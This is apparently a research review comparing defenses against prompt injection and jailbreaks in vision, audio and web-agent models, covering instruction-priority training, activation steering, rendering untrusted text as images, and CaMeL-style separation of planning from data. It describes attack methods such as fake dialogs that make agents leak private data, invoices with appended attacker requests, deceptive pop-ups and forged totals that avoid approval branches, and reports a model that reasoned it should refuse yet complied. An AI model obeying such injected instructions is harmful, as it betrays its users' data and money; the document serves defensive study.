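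The 8B results support the view less. On split requests, the three kinds of training ended within 1.2 points of one another, and the differences weren't significant. On mirrored requests, every kind of training left the model more vulnerable than the safety prompt alone. The trained models failed to decode only 3% to 5% of the mirrored images, compared with 23% for the prompted model. That doesn't obviously explain the higher vulnerability, because the table already excludes images the models failed to decode. Larger models may more readily apply a rule learned from text to images, which would fit SecPO's result on a 27B model, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

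The success rates also understate how often the models went along with a request. On split requests, the 8B model with mixed training complied fully in 4.4% of cases, but another 20.0% of its answers scored 4 out of 5. For the prompted model, 41.4% of answers scored 4. The scoring model agreed with human reviewers on 80 of 100 sampled answers and missed 12 of the 43 that they judged unsafe.

### Reading the image and applying the rule

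If models fail because they can't connect a picture to the rule, more training on pictures should help. *Attention Misses Visual Risk* (2025) offers some support for this explanation. Its experiments paired images of harmful written instructions with images of harmless ones and kept the accompanying text the same. The tested model paid too little attention to the words in the image, and its internal representations of the two cases were hard to tell apart. A safety prompt alone did not fix this, but text that explicitly mentioned the words in the image did, and adding a safety prompt then separated the cases further.

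But some failures in Sansoterra and colleagues' tests have a different cause. After mixed training, the 8B model discussed in its written reasoning how the system message related to the user's request in all 500 split cases, yet complied fully in 22 of them. In one, the model correctly decoded a request for faked before-and-after product photos and wrote that it should refuse harmful content, but supplied the steps anyway because the user had said they were for a game. More practice at reading images would not obviously have prevented this.

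In a further experiment, practice at reading was again not enough. The researchers trained the 4B model only on image examples without a conflict, so it learned to carry out requests in images but never had to override one. Attackers still succeeded with 22.6% of split requests and 24.2% of mirrored ones, compared with 7.4% and 9.8% after training on the full image set. The conflict-free examples make up only half of the full set, so the smaller amount of data may explain part of the gap. When requests were written plainly in the image, attackers succeeded 0% of the time, the same as after mixed training. The mixed-training result on that test is therefore weak evidence that the model had learned which instructions take priority.

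The model doesn't seem to learn the rule for only one channel, because training on images also improved its behavior on text. On IHEval, a text benchmark for conflicting instructions, the untrained 8B model with a short hint about priorities scored 49.3% on conflicts. Training on text raised this to 68.8%, and training on images alone raised it to 60.7%, more than half the gain from text training. On a set of written jailbreaks, image training and text training each cut the success rate from 31.0% with the safety prompt to about 13%. The image-trained model also answered more of the harmless requests in that set (82.8%, compared with 77.6% for the text-trained model). On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the image-trained model matched the original model's 82.6%, while the text-trained model fell to 76.0%.

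*SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) reports a similar effect for a guard model, a separate model that classifies content as safe or unsafe. The guard had no text-only training data, but its largest version averaged 83.7% on four text-only tasks, 1.2 points above the best guard built for text. Both studies started from models that had already learned a great deal from text, so neither shows that a model could learn such rules from images alone. But they are evidence against the idea that each channel needs an entirely separate defense. A more plausible version of the view is that models share one rule across channels but need training to apply it in each.

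### Instructions from someone other than the user

The main objection to using these results here is that the requests in them come from the user. A model that refuses harmful requests from its user may still obey a harmless-looking instruction in a stranger's screenshot. The training could even make the model more likely to obey instructions in an attacker's image, because it rewarded the model for carrying out pictured requests that broke no constraint.

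The same limitation applies to the study's SafeArena test, in which users ask a web agent to do harmful things. The 8B model's attack success rate fell from 23.2% with the safety prompt to 20.0% after text training, 21.6% after image training and 18.0% after mixed training. Text training did slightly better than image training, but the differences are small. The agent completed about 24% of harmless tasks in every condition.

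Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Modality Multi-Stage Adversarial Safety Training*, studied instructions from a third party. Their web agent receives a screenshot and an accessibility tree, a text list of the page's buttons, fields and labels. The attacker adds a fake dialog or form to the page to make the agent type in the user's private data. The researchers used the same attacker in every condition and controlled where the agent could see these additions. In 1,000 runs per condition with the open model Gemma 3 27B, the attack succeeded 24.1% of the time when the additions appeared only in the text list, 34.4% when they appeared only in the screenshot, and 35.7% when they appeared in both.

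Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to safety training that concentrates on text, but their experiment can't separate the effect of training from that of the attack's design. A fake error window depends on its appearance, most of which is lost when the window is reduced to a list of labels. Zhang and colleagues found in *Render Before Reading* that the gap can reverse when the attack uses plain instructions.

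They then trained a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, on attacks that altered the screenshot and the text list together. They first trained it to imitate a stronger model, then trained it on reasoning that kept to the user's task and never mentioned the attack. Finally, they had it play both attacker and agent against itself, rewarding the agent only if it finished the task without leaking data. On 100 tasks from VisualWebArena, a benchmark of realistic websites, the attack success rate fell from 41.2% to 21.4%.

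A security prompt on the untrained model did better on that measure, at 8.2%, but the agent completed only 3.1% of its tasks. With both the training and the prompt, 7.2% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 8.2% of its tasks, compared with 6.2% for the original model. Those completion rates are too low, and too uncertain with so few tasks, to show that utility improved. The benefit was clearer on simpler web tasks outside the training set, where the combination cut successful attacks from 18.9% to 4.5% and raised completed tasks from 14.0% to 25.0%.

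*MMA-SafetyBench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests agents with forged system alerts and similar elements on websites, desktops and phones, and in documents and video. Here too, telling the agent to put safety first lowered the attack success rate across nine models but did not stop every attack.

Liu and colleagues did not train a comparison model on the text list alone, so their results show that training with screenshots helps against injections, but not that it helps more than training on text would have.

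### Steering a model's activations

Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *ARGUS*, changed the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while it runs, and left its weights alone. They hoped this defense would work regardless of the channel, since text, images and sound all become activations in the same language model.

They first built a benchmark of questions about images, videos and sound recordings. They attacked images by attaching a panel of black text on white to one side of the picture. They inserted a three-second clip of such text into videos and a passage of synthetic speech into sound recordings. The test set has 1,000 cases per channel, each with an injected instruction to ignore other instructions and print a random string. The training set used other instructions and other opening phrases, so a defense could not succeed by memorizing the wording.

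The benchmark counts an attack as successful if the full string appears in the answer, and a broader measure also counts partial attempts. The benchmark measures utility as the share of user questions the model answers correctly, with and without an injection in the file.

Lu and colleagues tested whether a model's activations indicate whose instruction it is following. They gave the model a file containing an injection, followed by either the correct answer to the user or the answer the attacker wanted. They recorded the activations $a$ at each layer and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two cases apart. The probe computes a score $w \cdot a + b$, which is positive when the model appears to be following the attacker. It was almost perfectly accurate at most layers. That accuracy might only reflect the different answers, but shifting the activations along $w$ also changed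 the model's behavior. Shifting them in one direction made the model follow the user more often, and shifting them in the opposite direction made it follow the attacker more often.

Pushing too hard made the answers worse. Lu and colleagues therefore found several independent directions that separated the two cases and searched for the combination that best preserved correct answers to the user. They also adjusted the strength of the push. After a fixed push on the first token, the method subtracts $\alpha w$ from the activation, with

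$$\alpha = \max\left(0, \frac{w \cdot a + b + \tau}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\right)$$

This is just enough to lower the score to $-\tau$, a typical value for a model that is following the user. For example, if $\tau$ is 2 and $\lVert w \rVert^2$ is 1, an activation with a score of 3 gets a push of 5, which takes it to $-2$. An activation that already scores $-4$ gets no push.

ARGUS adds two checks to this steering. A probe in an early layer checks the file for an injection, and steering starts only if it detects one. A probe in a late layer checks the finished answer, and ARGUS replaces that answer with a refusal if the model still seems to be following the attacker.

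The comparison covered random noise added to the file, editing models that try to remove the injection, two kinds of defensive prompt, and adversarial training with the preference method from *SecAlign*. The image and video tests used Qwen2-VL-7B, and the audio tests used Kimi-Audio-7B. Each table cell gives the attack success rate, then the share of user questions answered correctly despite the attack, both in percent.

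| Defense | Images | Video | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1 / 30.9 | 28.2 / 25.4 | 12.6 / 45.6 |
| Prompt warning of injections | 10.7 / 38.2 | 26.9 / 25.4 | 27.9 / 7.5 |
| Prompt to ignore instructions in the file | 31.5 / 24.5 | 32.9 / 21.8 | 28.0 / 24.3 |
| Noise | 7.6 / 34.3 | 9.6 / 18.7 | 0.0 / 42.8 |
| Removal by an editing model | 0.0 / 48.5 | 1.5 / 32.5 | not available |
| Adversarial training | 2.3 / 41.1 | 1.6 / 35.9 | 1.4 / 55.8 |
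| ARGUS | 0.1 / 46.3 | 0.1 / 37.8 | 0.0 / 58.0 |

Without any attack or defense, the models answered 49.6% of questions correctly for images, 37.6% for video and 65.7% for sound. Compared with these baselines, ARGUS lowered accuracy a little on images and video and somewhat more on sound. Removal did slightly better on images but took about 13 seconds per image and nearly ten minutes per video, whereas ARGUS added a few milliseconds. On three other models, ARGUS again kept the attack success rate at or below 0.2%.

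Warning prompts are the clearest case of a text defense that carried over badly. Telling the model to ignore instructions in the file made attacks more successful in all three channels. Lu and colleagues suspect that the warning draws attention to the injection. But the effect depends on the model, and on InternVL3.5-8B the warning cut the success rate of image attacks from 8.6% to 1.0%.

ARGUS itself needed fitting to each channel. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and strength, and trained the probes, separately for images, video and sound, even though images and video ran on the same model. The method works in several channels, but the experiments leave open whether a single fitted defense would work across them. In particular, they did not test whether a direction found with text or images would also stop spoken injections.

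### Training on injections in each channel

A later comparison was less favorable to ARGUS. *Erase the Injected Region* (Hong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested it on the same benchmark with Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that takes text, images, sound and video. On the 3B version, ARGUS reduced the success rate of sound attacks from 8.5% to 0.1%, but the model answered only 33.1% of user questions about the attacked recordings, compared with 60.6% for clean recordings without a defense. The injection almost never produced the attacker's string, but it still strongly affected the model's predictions.

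The final check also transferred poorly to other tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems in text, the version fitted to sound refused 96.0% of the time and the version fitted to images 82.9%. Both were fitted to one narrow set of examples, so they may have picked up features of the benchmark instead of a general sign of injection. Hong and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own defense, on a model that ARGUS's designers had not used.

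Their method, ERASE, resembles SecPO in using the original model's response to an injection-free input as the target. During training they know where the injection is, so they cover it with a white patch, silence or black frames. The model in training answers the attacked file. At each token, the loss measures how far its prediction is from that of the frozen original model, which receives the erased file:

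$$\ell_t = \text{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{erased}}, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{\text{attacked}}, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far. After training, the model reads incoming files as they are, with nothing erased.

The choice of a blank matters most for sound, where inserting an injection lengthens the recording. When the researchers used the original clean recording as the reference instead of the silenced version, the trained model blocked attacks equally well but transcribed speech much worse, with an error rate of 22.1% compared with 8.8%. Text training has no obvious equivalent of this problem, so a method taken from text may need changes even when its main idea works.

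ERASE stopped all attacks in the original test set, and the 3B model answered 60.1% of questions about attacked recordings. In a second test with 75 more varied instructions, including translation and advertising, at most 0.2% of attacks succeeded fully in any channel. Before training, 52.5% of audio attacks on the 7B model had succeeded fully.

Hong and colleagues also retrained two text defenses, Meta-SecAlign and SecOPD, on injections in each channel. Both reduced successful attacks in the original test set to 0.1% or less. The 3B models trained with them answered 54.0% and 58.5% of questions about attacked recordings, well above ARGUS. These methods work outside text when the training includes examples from the new channel. But the study didn't test a model trained only on text injections against attacks through images or sound, so it doesn't show that the new examples were necessary.

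The zeros also come from fixed injections, and Hong and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the defense. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) let an LLM revise deceptive pop-ups for up to ten rounds using feedback from the defense. These attacks succeeded 91.9% of the time on average against ten defenses for screenshot-based agents, including detectors that inspect the image. The study did not test ARGUS or ERASE.

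## The view that models obey images less than text

Zhang and colleagues, at ETH Zurich and Leiden University, argue in *Render Before Reading* (September 2026) that attacks work less well through images than through text. In their experiments, models were less likely to follow an instruction in a picture than the same instruction typed as text, even though they could read both. The researchers used this difference to build a defense that turns untrusted text into a picture before the model reads it.

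Their first test involved no attacker. They wrote 21 pairs of conflicting instructions, such as to reply "HELLO" or "GOODBYE", or to answer in French or German. They gave the model one instruction as text and the other as an image. They varied which instruction was in the image and which came first, and ran every arrangement five times, making 420 queries to each of six models.

When a model received only one instruction, it nearly always complied, whether the instruction was in text or in an image. When a text instruction conflicted with an image instruction, every model followed the text more often, about 2 times as often for Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 300 times as often for Kimi-K2.6. The Kimi figure is rough, because over 420 queries it would mean that the model followed the image only about once.

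Poor reading can't explain this result, but the test differs from a prompt injection in two ways. Neither instruction came from a third party, and the model could follow only one of them. A model can usually follow both the user's instruction and an injected one. For example, an agent can summarize an email and also make a payment that the email requests.

The preference may also have more than one source. *Words or Vision* (2025) found that models tend to favor text when it contradicts an image, and suggested text-heavy training as the cause. In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) separate the strength of the evidence in each channel from the weight a model gives that channel, and show that a model can follow the text while giving more weight to images. If instructions work similarly, models could obey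 text more often because it is a clearer signal, not because they give images less weight.

### Turning untrusted text into a picture

The defense, called Pictionary, adds a small rendering program between the agent's software and the model. The program draws untrusted documents and tool outputs as black letters on a white background, without filtering or rewriting them, and the model receives the picture in place of the text. The software usually can't detect which tool outputs an attacker has influenced, so Pictionary renders all of them. The system message, the user's request and the tool descriptions remain text. An attacker can still type a fake delimiter or a fake user message into a web page, but the model receives it only as part of a picture.

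Zhang and colleagues tested ten models with seven fixed attack templates on two benchmarks. In DirectInject, which they built, the user asks for a summary of a document and answers to three questions about it. The document contains an instruction to call an unrelated tool, and the attack succeeds if the model calls that tool. In AgentDojo, the other benchmark, an attack succeeds only if it achieves its exact goal. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

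| Model | DirectInject, text | DirectInject, image | AgentDojo, text | AgentDojo, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 14.3 | 0 | 14.6 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 75.0 | 0 | 29.2 | 7.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.4 | 7.1 | 50.8 | 12.3 |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 96.4 | 58.9 | 60.8 | 22.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100 | 64.3 | 32.3 | 23.8 |
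| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.2 | 55.4 | 83.1 | 41.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100 | 46.4 | 90.0 | 49.2 |

Rendering never made an attack more successful, but the benefit varied widely. It stopped every DirectInject attack on GPT-5.4 mini, while Grok 4.3 still made the attacker's call in nearly two thirds of cases.

Some of the drop on AgentDojo could come from models misreading details. When the models transcribed rendered pages, they got at least 97.2% of words right, but Claude Haiku 4.5 got only 92.7% of the words that contained digits or parts of email and web addresses. AgentDojo counts an agent as safe if it obeys the attacker but sends the money to a garbled account number. When the researchers also counted attempts with wrong details, the image figures rose by at most 6.2 points, and the gap between text and images remained.

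*What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an independent follow-up, provides more direct evidence that the channel matters. The researchers put commands into 191 documents and gave the documents to six models as text or as page images. Some commands told the model to add a marker to its answer or put the answer in a certain format. On 89 of the documents, Qwen3-VL-8B carried out these commands 71.0% of the time from the text and 1.1% of the time from the images. When the model received imperfect OCR transcripts of the same images as text, it carried them out 41.8% of the time, so the commands regained much of their effect.

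Models also recognized commands that they did not follow. GPT-5-nano could transcribe and identify more than half of these commands in images but carried out none of them. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite mostly did not carry out the operation when the user prohibited it, but did so every time from the same pages when the user explicitly permitted it.

Liu and colleagues also blocked the rest of Qwen3-VL-8B from using the positions that held the command. This reduced the success rate of commands to add a marker from 90.6% to zero in text, but only from 53.1% to 46.9% in images, because the image encoder had already spread the command across other parts of the page. Blocking the whole page did stop the command. A defense that locates an injected sentence and masks its position inside the model could therefore work on text and fail on images. For images, it would have to remove the words before the encoder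 processes the picture.

### Pooled attacks by programs and people

Zhang and colleagues also used three adaptive attackers, all of which could optimize their attacks against images as well as text. One was a small language model that learned to write short additions to existing templates. Another was an LLM agent that rewrote whole templates based on the target's responses. The third was a group of seven hired experts, who spent 144 hours on the task at a cost of about $20,000.

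The researchers pooled the resulting attacks and tried each one in both forms on six models, using AgentDojo's banking tasks. They counted a case as a failure for the model if any attack in the pool succeeded.

| Model | Text | Image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% |
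| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 97.8% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 improved the most, but its text figure was measured on an unusually compliant agent. With the default system message, no attack succeeded in the reported trials, partly because the model often put off payments when the details were unclear. The researchers added a message telling it that it had enough information to act and should not ask for clarification.

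Rendering made almost no difference to Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and little difference to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the two models that were hardest to attack through text. The human attackers' results for those two models cover 42 cases and match the percentages in the table, so rendering prevented one successful attack on each model. An agent that already runs on a resistant model therefore gains little from Pictionary, at least against these attacks.

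One of the plainest and most effective human strategies was to write an ordinary invoice and put the attacker's request at the bottom, without claiming any special authority. One such invoice worked as text against all four models the experts targeted, and as an image against three of them.

The image figures may be lower than a better search would produce. On a larger set of AgentDojo tasks, templates that the LLM agent had optimized as text succeeded against GPT-5.4 mini in 21.3% of cases when rendered as images, compared with 4.0% for templates it had optimized directly against images. The search on images had therefore missed more effective attacks.

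For some models, a much smaller search was enough to close most of the gap between images and text. Liu and colleagues ranked 16 wordings of each command on one set of documents and tried the best eight on another. With a single wording, Qwen3-VL-8B added the attacker's marker 37.4 percentage points less often when the command was in an image than when it was in text, and the difference fell to 3.3 points with eight. The gap also largely closed for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on commands to add a marker or change the format, but a clear gap remained for GPT-5-nano throughout.

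The type of command matters too. Qwen3-VL-8B replaced its whole answer with the attacker's phrase 78.0% of the time when the command was in an image and 98.7% of the time when it was in text, without any search. None of the other five models did so in more than about 1% of image cases. Averaging over different commands would have hidden Qwen3-VL-8B's weakness.

With Pictionary, the defender chooses how the attacker's words look. Liu and colleagues found that larger type and sharper images made commands more effective. Increasing the font size from 20 to 32 raised the success rate of the replacement attack on Qwen3-VL-8B by more than 25 points. A defender could use small, coarse lettering, but at the coarsest setting the model's score on ordinary questions fell from 48.7 to 42.2. Zhang and colleagues had more success placing the text inside a mock page of search results, which lowered the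 attack's success rate by a further 6 to 8 points on three of the models that plain rendering had protected least.

They also compared Pictionary with three defenses that filter or detect injections in text. On three attack templates, Pictionary allowed 3.6% of attacks on each of three models, while the best of the other defenses allowed between 12.5% and 32.1%. But they didn't optimize the attacks against each defense separately, so the comparison doesn't show which would work best against an attacker who knew which defense was in use.

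### What rendering costs

Code editing suffered the most. Zhang and colleagues gave three agents 100 real software problems from SWE-bench Verified and rendered every tool output as an image. Kimi-K2.6 solved 65% with or without rendering, but GPT-5.4 mini fell from 66% to 56% and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 66% to 57%. To change a line of code, these agents must first quote the existing text exactly, so a missing underscore makes the edit fail. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of edits that failed because the quoted text did not match rose from 0.8% to 37.4%. The number of solved problems fell much less because the agents could try again.

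Tasks that depend on the general meaning of a document were less affected. On τ²-Bench, a set of customer-service conversations, the success rates of the same three agents fell by 0.9 to 2.1 percentage points. On AgentDojo tasks with long tool outputs, Claude Haiku 4.5 was useful in only 14% of cases when each output arrived as one tall image, partly because the provider rejected images over 8,000 pixels high. Splitting the output into pages raised that figure to 99%, compared with 90% for text.

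Liu and colleagues also found that some models did worse with images on questions that required combining two passages. Qwen3-VL-8B's score fell from 59.2 with text to 36.7 with images, although three of the other five models showed no drop. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) attributes this sort of loss to models' tendency to do less step-by-step reasoning when text is presented as an image. The same tendency might contribute to Pictionary's protection, since many injections require the model to take an extra step.

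Images are also more expensive to process. A typical tool output in τ²-Bench takes about 60 tokens as text, but providers charged for roughly 700 to 1,350 tokens when it was sent as an image. The total cost of a task rose by only 26% to 55%, because the system message and tool descriptions make up much of each prompt and remain text.

### Why text might carry more authority

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to instruction tuning, the training stage that teaches a model to follow requests rather than just continue text. Almost all the instructions in this stage are written, so a model could learn to obey text without learning to obey images. The same reasoning applies to other channels, and converting untrusted text to speech also made attacks succeed less often.

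The researchers tested this explanation by comparing four open models before and after instruction tuning. The table shows their attack success rates on DirectInject.

| Model | Text, before tuning | Text, after tuning | Image, before tuning | Image, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 9.5% | 26.2% | 0% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.4% | 69.0% | 0% | 4.8% |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 14.3% | 90.5% | 0% | 0% |
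| InternVL3.5-38B | 50.0% | 57.1% | 2.4% | 4.8% |

After instruction tuning, the success rate of text attacks rose on every model, and it rose more than that of image attacks. But the largest model already had a gap of 47.6 points between the two before tuning, so tuning can't be the only cause. The low figures for the other untuned models are also hard to interpret, because both kinds of attack will usually fail on a model that rarely produces a working tool call. The tuned and untuned versions of each model also differ in all the training that the developer added between them, not just in the form of the instructions.

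In the other test, Zhang and colleagues trained three open models to answer 12,379 harmless instructions presented as pictures. The examples contained no attacks, but after the training the success rate of image attacks on DirectInject was 13 to 19 percentage points higher on all three models. The researchers had frozen the part of each model that encodes images, so the change must have come from how the language model used the encoded images.

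This is better evidence than the comparison of released models, but it lacks a control. The researchers did not train the same models on the same instructions presented as text, or report whether attacks through text also became more successful, so the extra training might have made the models more obedient in general. If the effect is specific to images, defenses that also train models to carry out harmless requests in pictures, like that of Sansoterra and colleagues, could make an attacker's image more effective.

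*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) offers a different explanation for why injections work. It found that models infer who wrote a piece of text from how it sounds, and often ignore the label that states its source. An instruction in a web page succeeds when the model represents it as the user's. The paper studied text, but a similar process might operate in images. A page of printed words may look less like a user's message than typed text does, and a page of search results less still, which would fit the effect of Pictionary's alternative layout. If so, an attacker could recover some of the lost effectiveness by making the text sound more like the user. Liu and colleagues' most effective wording in images repeated the user's own question, although that wording was also the most effective, or tied for most effective, in text.

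### Refusing harm and obeying instructions

Jailbreak studies often seem to reach the opposite conclusion. *MMAligner* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 972 harmful requests in text-only form with versions that combined text and a picture. With pictures, the refusal rate fell by 26 percentage points for GPT-5.4 mini and 22 for Gemini 3 Flash. Yet Pictionary cut the success rate of fixed DirectInject attacks on GPT-5.4 mini from 75% to zero.

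Both results can be true because the experiments measure different behavior. A jailbreak comes from the user, so only a refusal can stop it, while an injection can also fail because the model doesn't treat it as an instruction to follow.

A simple calculation shows how one change of channel can have both effects. Let $o$ be the probability that the model treats an instruction as something to carry out, and $r$ the probability that it then refuses because the request is harmful. The attack succeeds with probability

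$$P = o\,(1-r)$$

Suppose that moving an instruction from text to an image lowers $o$ from 0.8 to 0.3 and lowers $r$ for a harmful request from 0.9 to 0.5.

| Attack | Text | Image |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak in which the user asks the model to comply ($o = 1$) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Injection with a harmless-looking request ($r = 0$) | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Injection with an openly harmful request | 0.08 | 0.15 |

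The last row shows a possible weakness of Pictionary. If an injection asks for something the model would normally refuse, turning it into a picture could make it more successful. Zhang and colleagues saw no such increase, but most of their injections asked for actions a user might well request, such as booking a flight or transferring money.

The effect of images on refusal also varies. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) gave four models 1,000 jailbreak prompts as text and as pictures. The prompts succeeded more often as text on GPT-4o (36% compared with 8%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (47% compared with 22%), and about equally often in both forms on Qwen3-VL-4B. Part of the explanation is that some jailbreaks depend on exact strings of characters found by a computer search. On GPT-4o, these succeeded 76.4% of the time as text and 4.9% as pictures, so rendering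 them as pictures probably disabled the jailbreaks themselves. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) reports that attaching a blank image raised refusals by 54 points on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, found that refusal in ten open models depended mainly on the text of the user's request. When they paired a harmless question with a harmful image, nine of the models refused less than 26% of the time. When they paired a harmless question with images that showed a harmful request as text, the models refused in 11% to 60% of cases. Words in an image can therefore trigger a refusal, which an attacker could exploit if the only aim was to stop an agent from doing its job.

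A model that resists commands in images may also still be misled by false statements in them. *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (Chen and Ghadiyaram, 2026) tested whether models would give a wrong answer about a video if the attacker stated that answer. On one benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave the attacker's answer 49.8% of the time when the statement appeared on screen and 36.6% when it appeared in the text prompt. Text was more effective on two of the other three models. An attacker who wants an agent to buy the wrong product may only need it to act on a false rating, and Pictionary offers no clear protection against that.

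### Content that arrives as an image

Pictionary doesn't help when untrusted content is already a picture, such as a scan or a screenshot. The model may still be less inclined to obey it than the same words in text, but the defender can't reduce its authority further by turning it into an image. The attacker may also control the size, position and style of the lettering, which the defender chooses when using Pictionary. Chen and colleagues showed with Repeat-After-Me that attackers who adapt to the model can succeed this way.

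Agents that operate a computer are a particularly difficult case because their job is to act on what they see. In the adaptive pop-up tests by Zhang and colleagues at the University of Utah, the pop-ups showed ordinary notices, such as a request to sign in again, without stating the attacker's goal. The button led to a page or file the attacker had chosen. Clicking such a button is often a normal part of using a website, so an agent that is reluctant to obey commands in pictures may still click it. Agents that also received a list of the page's buttons and fields did no better than those that saw only the screenshot.

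Developers also have reasons to make models more responsive to words in images. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models as planners for robots and image editors. The models read signs well but often left them out of their plans, including useful ones such as a notice that a microwave was out of order. Training models to act on such signs would make them more useful, but Zhang and colleagues' experiment with harmless instructions in images suggests that it could also weaken the protection that Pictionary relies on. Zhang and colleagues expect training models to operate screens to have the same effect.

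No study has tested that prediction directly. *MIRAGE* (2026) found that all five phone-operating agents it tested were vulnerable to on-screen injections, but it left out models built specifically for operating screens. Results for Anthropic's models are mixed. VentureBeat reports that injections against Claude Opus 4.6, tested without extra safeguards, never succeeded in 200 attempts in a coding environment, while a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface. The tasks differed as well as the channel, so the gap can't be attributed to images alone. For the newer Claude Opus 5, The Decoder reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, so working in a browser doesn't necessarily make an agent easier to hijack.

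## The view that the boundary should be enforced outside the model

The three views so far concern how a model treats words it should not obey, and none guarantees that the model will always treat them correctly. Attacks on SecPO's trained model still succeeded in 13.3% of cases when the attacker had 800 attempts. Zhang and colleagues, who designed Pictionary, write that a strong enough adaptive attacker gets past essentially all existing defenses, though they credit designs outside the model with stronger and sometimes provable guarantees. People who hold the fourth view conclude that developers should expect some injection to succeed eventually, in one channel or another, and should design the software around the model so that a hijacked model can do little.

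Controls on an agent's actions don't depend on whether an injection arrives through text, an image, audio or a file, which makes them attractive for agents that read images. But some designs that enforce the boundary outside the model still have a model process the attacker's image, and that step can fail.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

In April 2023 Simon Willison proposed splitting an agent between two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and decides what to do, but never reads untrusted content. A quarantined model reads the untrusted content but has no tools. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, builds on this idea. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how its parts fit together.

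Suppose that the owner of a small business tells an agent to pay the Northfield Printing invoice in a scanned file, using the account number in the firm's supplier list. The privileged model sees only this request and a description of the available tools. From these it writes a short program:

```
scan = read_file("invoice.png")
supplier = find_supplier("Northfield Printing")
amount = ask_quarantined("What is the total due?", scan, type=number)
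send_payment(account=supplier.account, amount=amount)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line. It shows the scan only to the quarantined model, which returns a number. The interpreter stores the number without showing it to the privileged model, and records where each value came from. Here the account number comes from a list that the business controls, while the amount comes from a document that a stranger may have written. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against security policies. A policy might allow an email containing private data to go only to people with permission to read it.

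Suppose the scan also contains an instruction, in small print, to forward the firm's bank statements to an outside address. The quarantined model may be completely fooled, but it has no tools, and no line of the program sends bank statements. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity, which means that the agent's actions can't depart from a plan based on trusted information. It holds no matter how persuasive the instruction is, or whether the attacker typed it, printed it or computed it as a pixel perturbation.

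The attacker can still influence the quarantined model's answer. If the real total is $940 and the model reads $9,400 from the scan, the program pays $9,400. A forged invoice can cause this without an injected instruction. An attacker can also exploit branches in the plan. If the program pays totals under $1,000 automatically and requires the owner's approval for larger ones, a forged total of $990 avoids the approval step. CaMeL permits this because untrusted data may select among a plan's existing branches, though it can't add new ones.

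Policies are meant to catch such cases, and some are easier to write than others. In the example, the plan takes the account number from the supplier list, so a false number on the scan has no effect. If the plan had taken it from the scan, a policy could block payments to any account that the firm hadn't listed. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes a similar case in which an injection alters a recipient's address and CaMeL's tracking blocks the transfer. A policy for the amount is harder to write, because the correct figure also comes from the scan. A policy against paying amounts from untrusted documents would stop every invoice until the owner approved it, unless the software could compare the total with a purchase order.

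The policies also take only limited account of how actions add up over time. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which proposes extending CaMeL, describes them as "procedural and temporally local". For instance, a limit on single payments would not by itself stop a series of smaller ones.

### What happens with and without policies

CaMeL, which enforces control-flow integrity, blocks nearly all injections on the AgentDojo benchmark while keeping task performance comparable, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) examines the two injections that succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation. In one, the task sent the agent to a document for payment instructions, a case CaMeL's threat model excludes. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark's string matching counted the quotation as a successful attack.

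*The LLMbda Calculus* also reports new runs that make CaMeL look more dependent on its policies. In one task, the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a loop that could call any tool the file named, so the trusted plan itself gave the file control. With policy checks off, an attack succeeded this way. In one category of attacks on the model MiMo-v2.5, 138 of 141 injections succeeded without policies. With the checks on, every attack failed, but the agent became much less able to finish its legitimate work.

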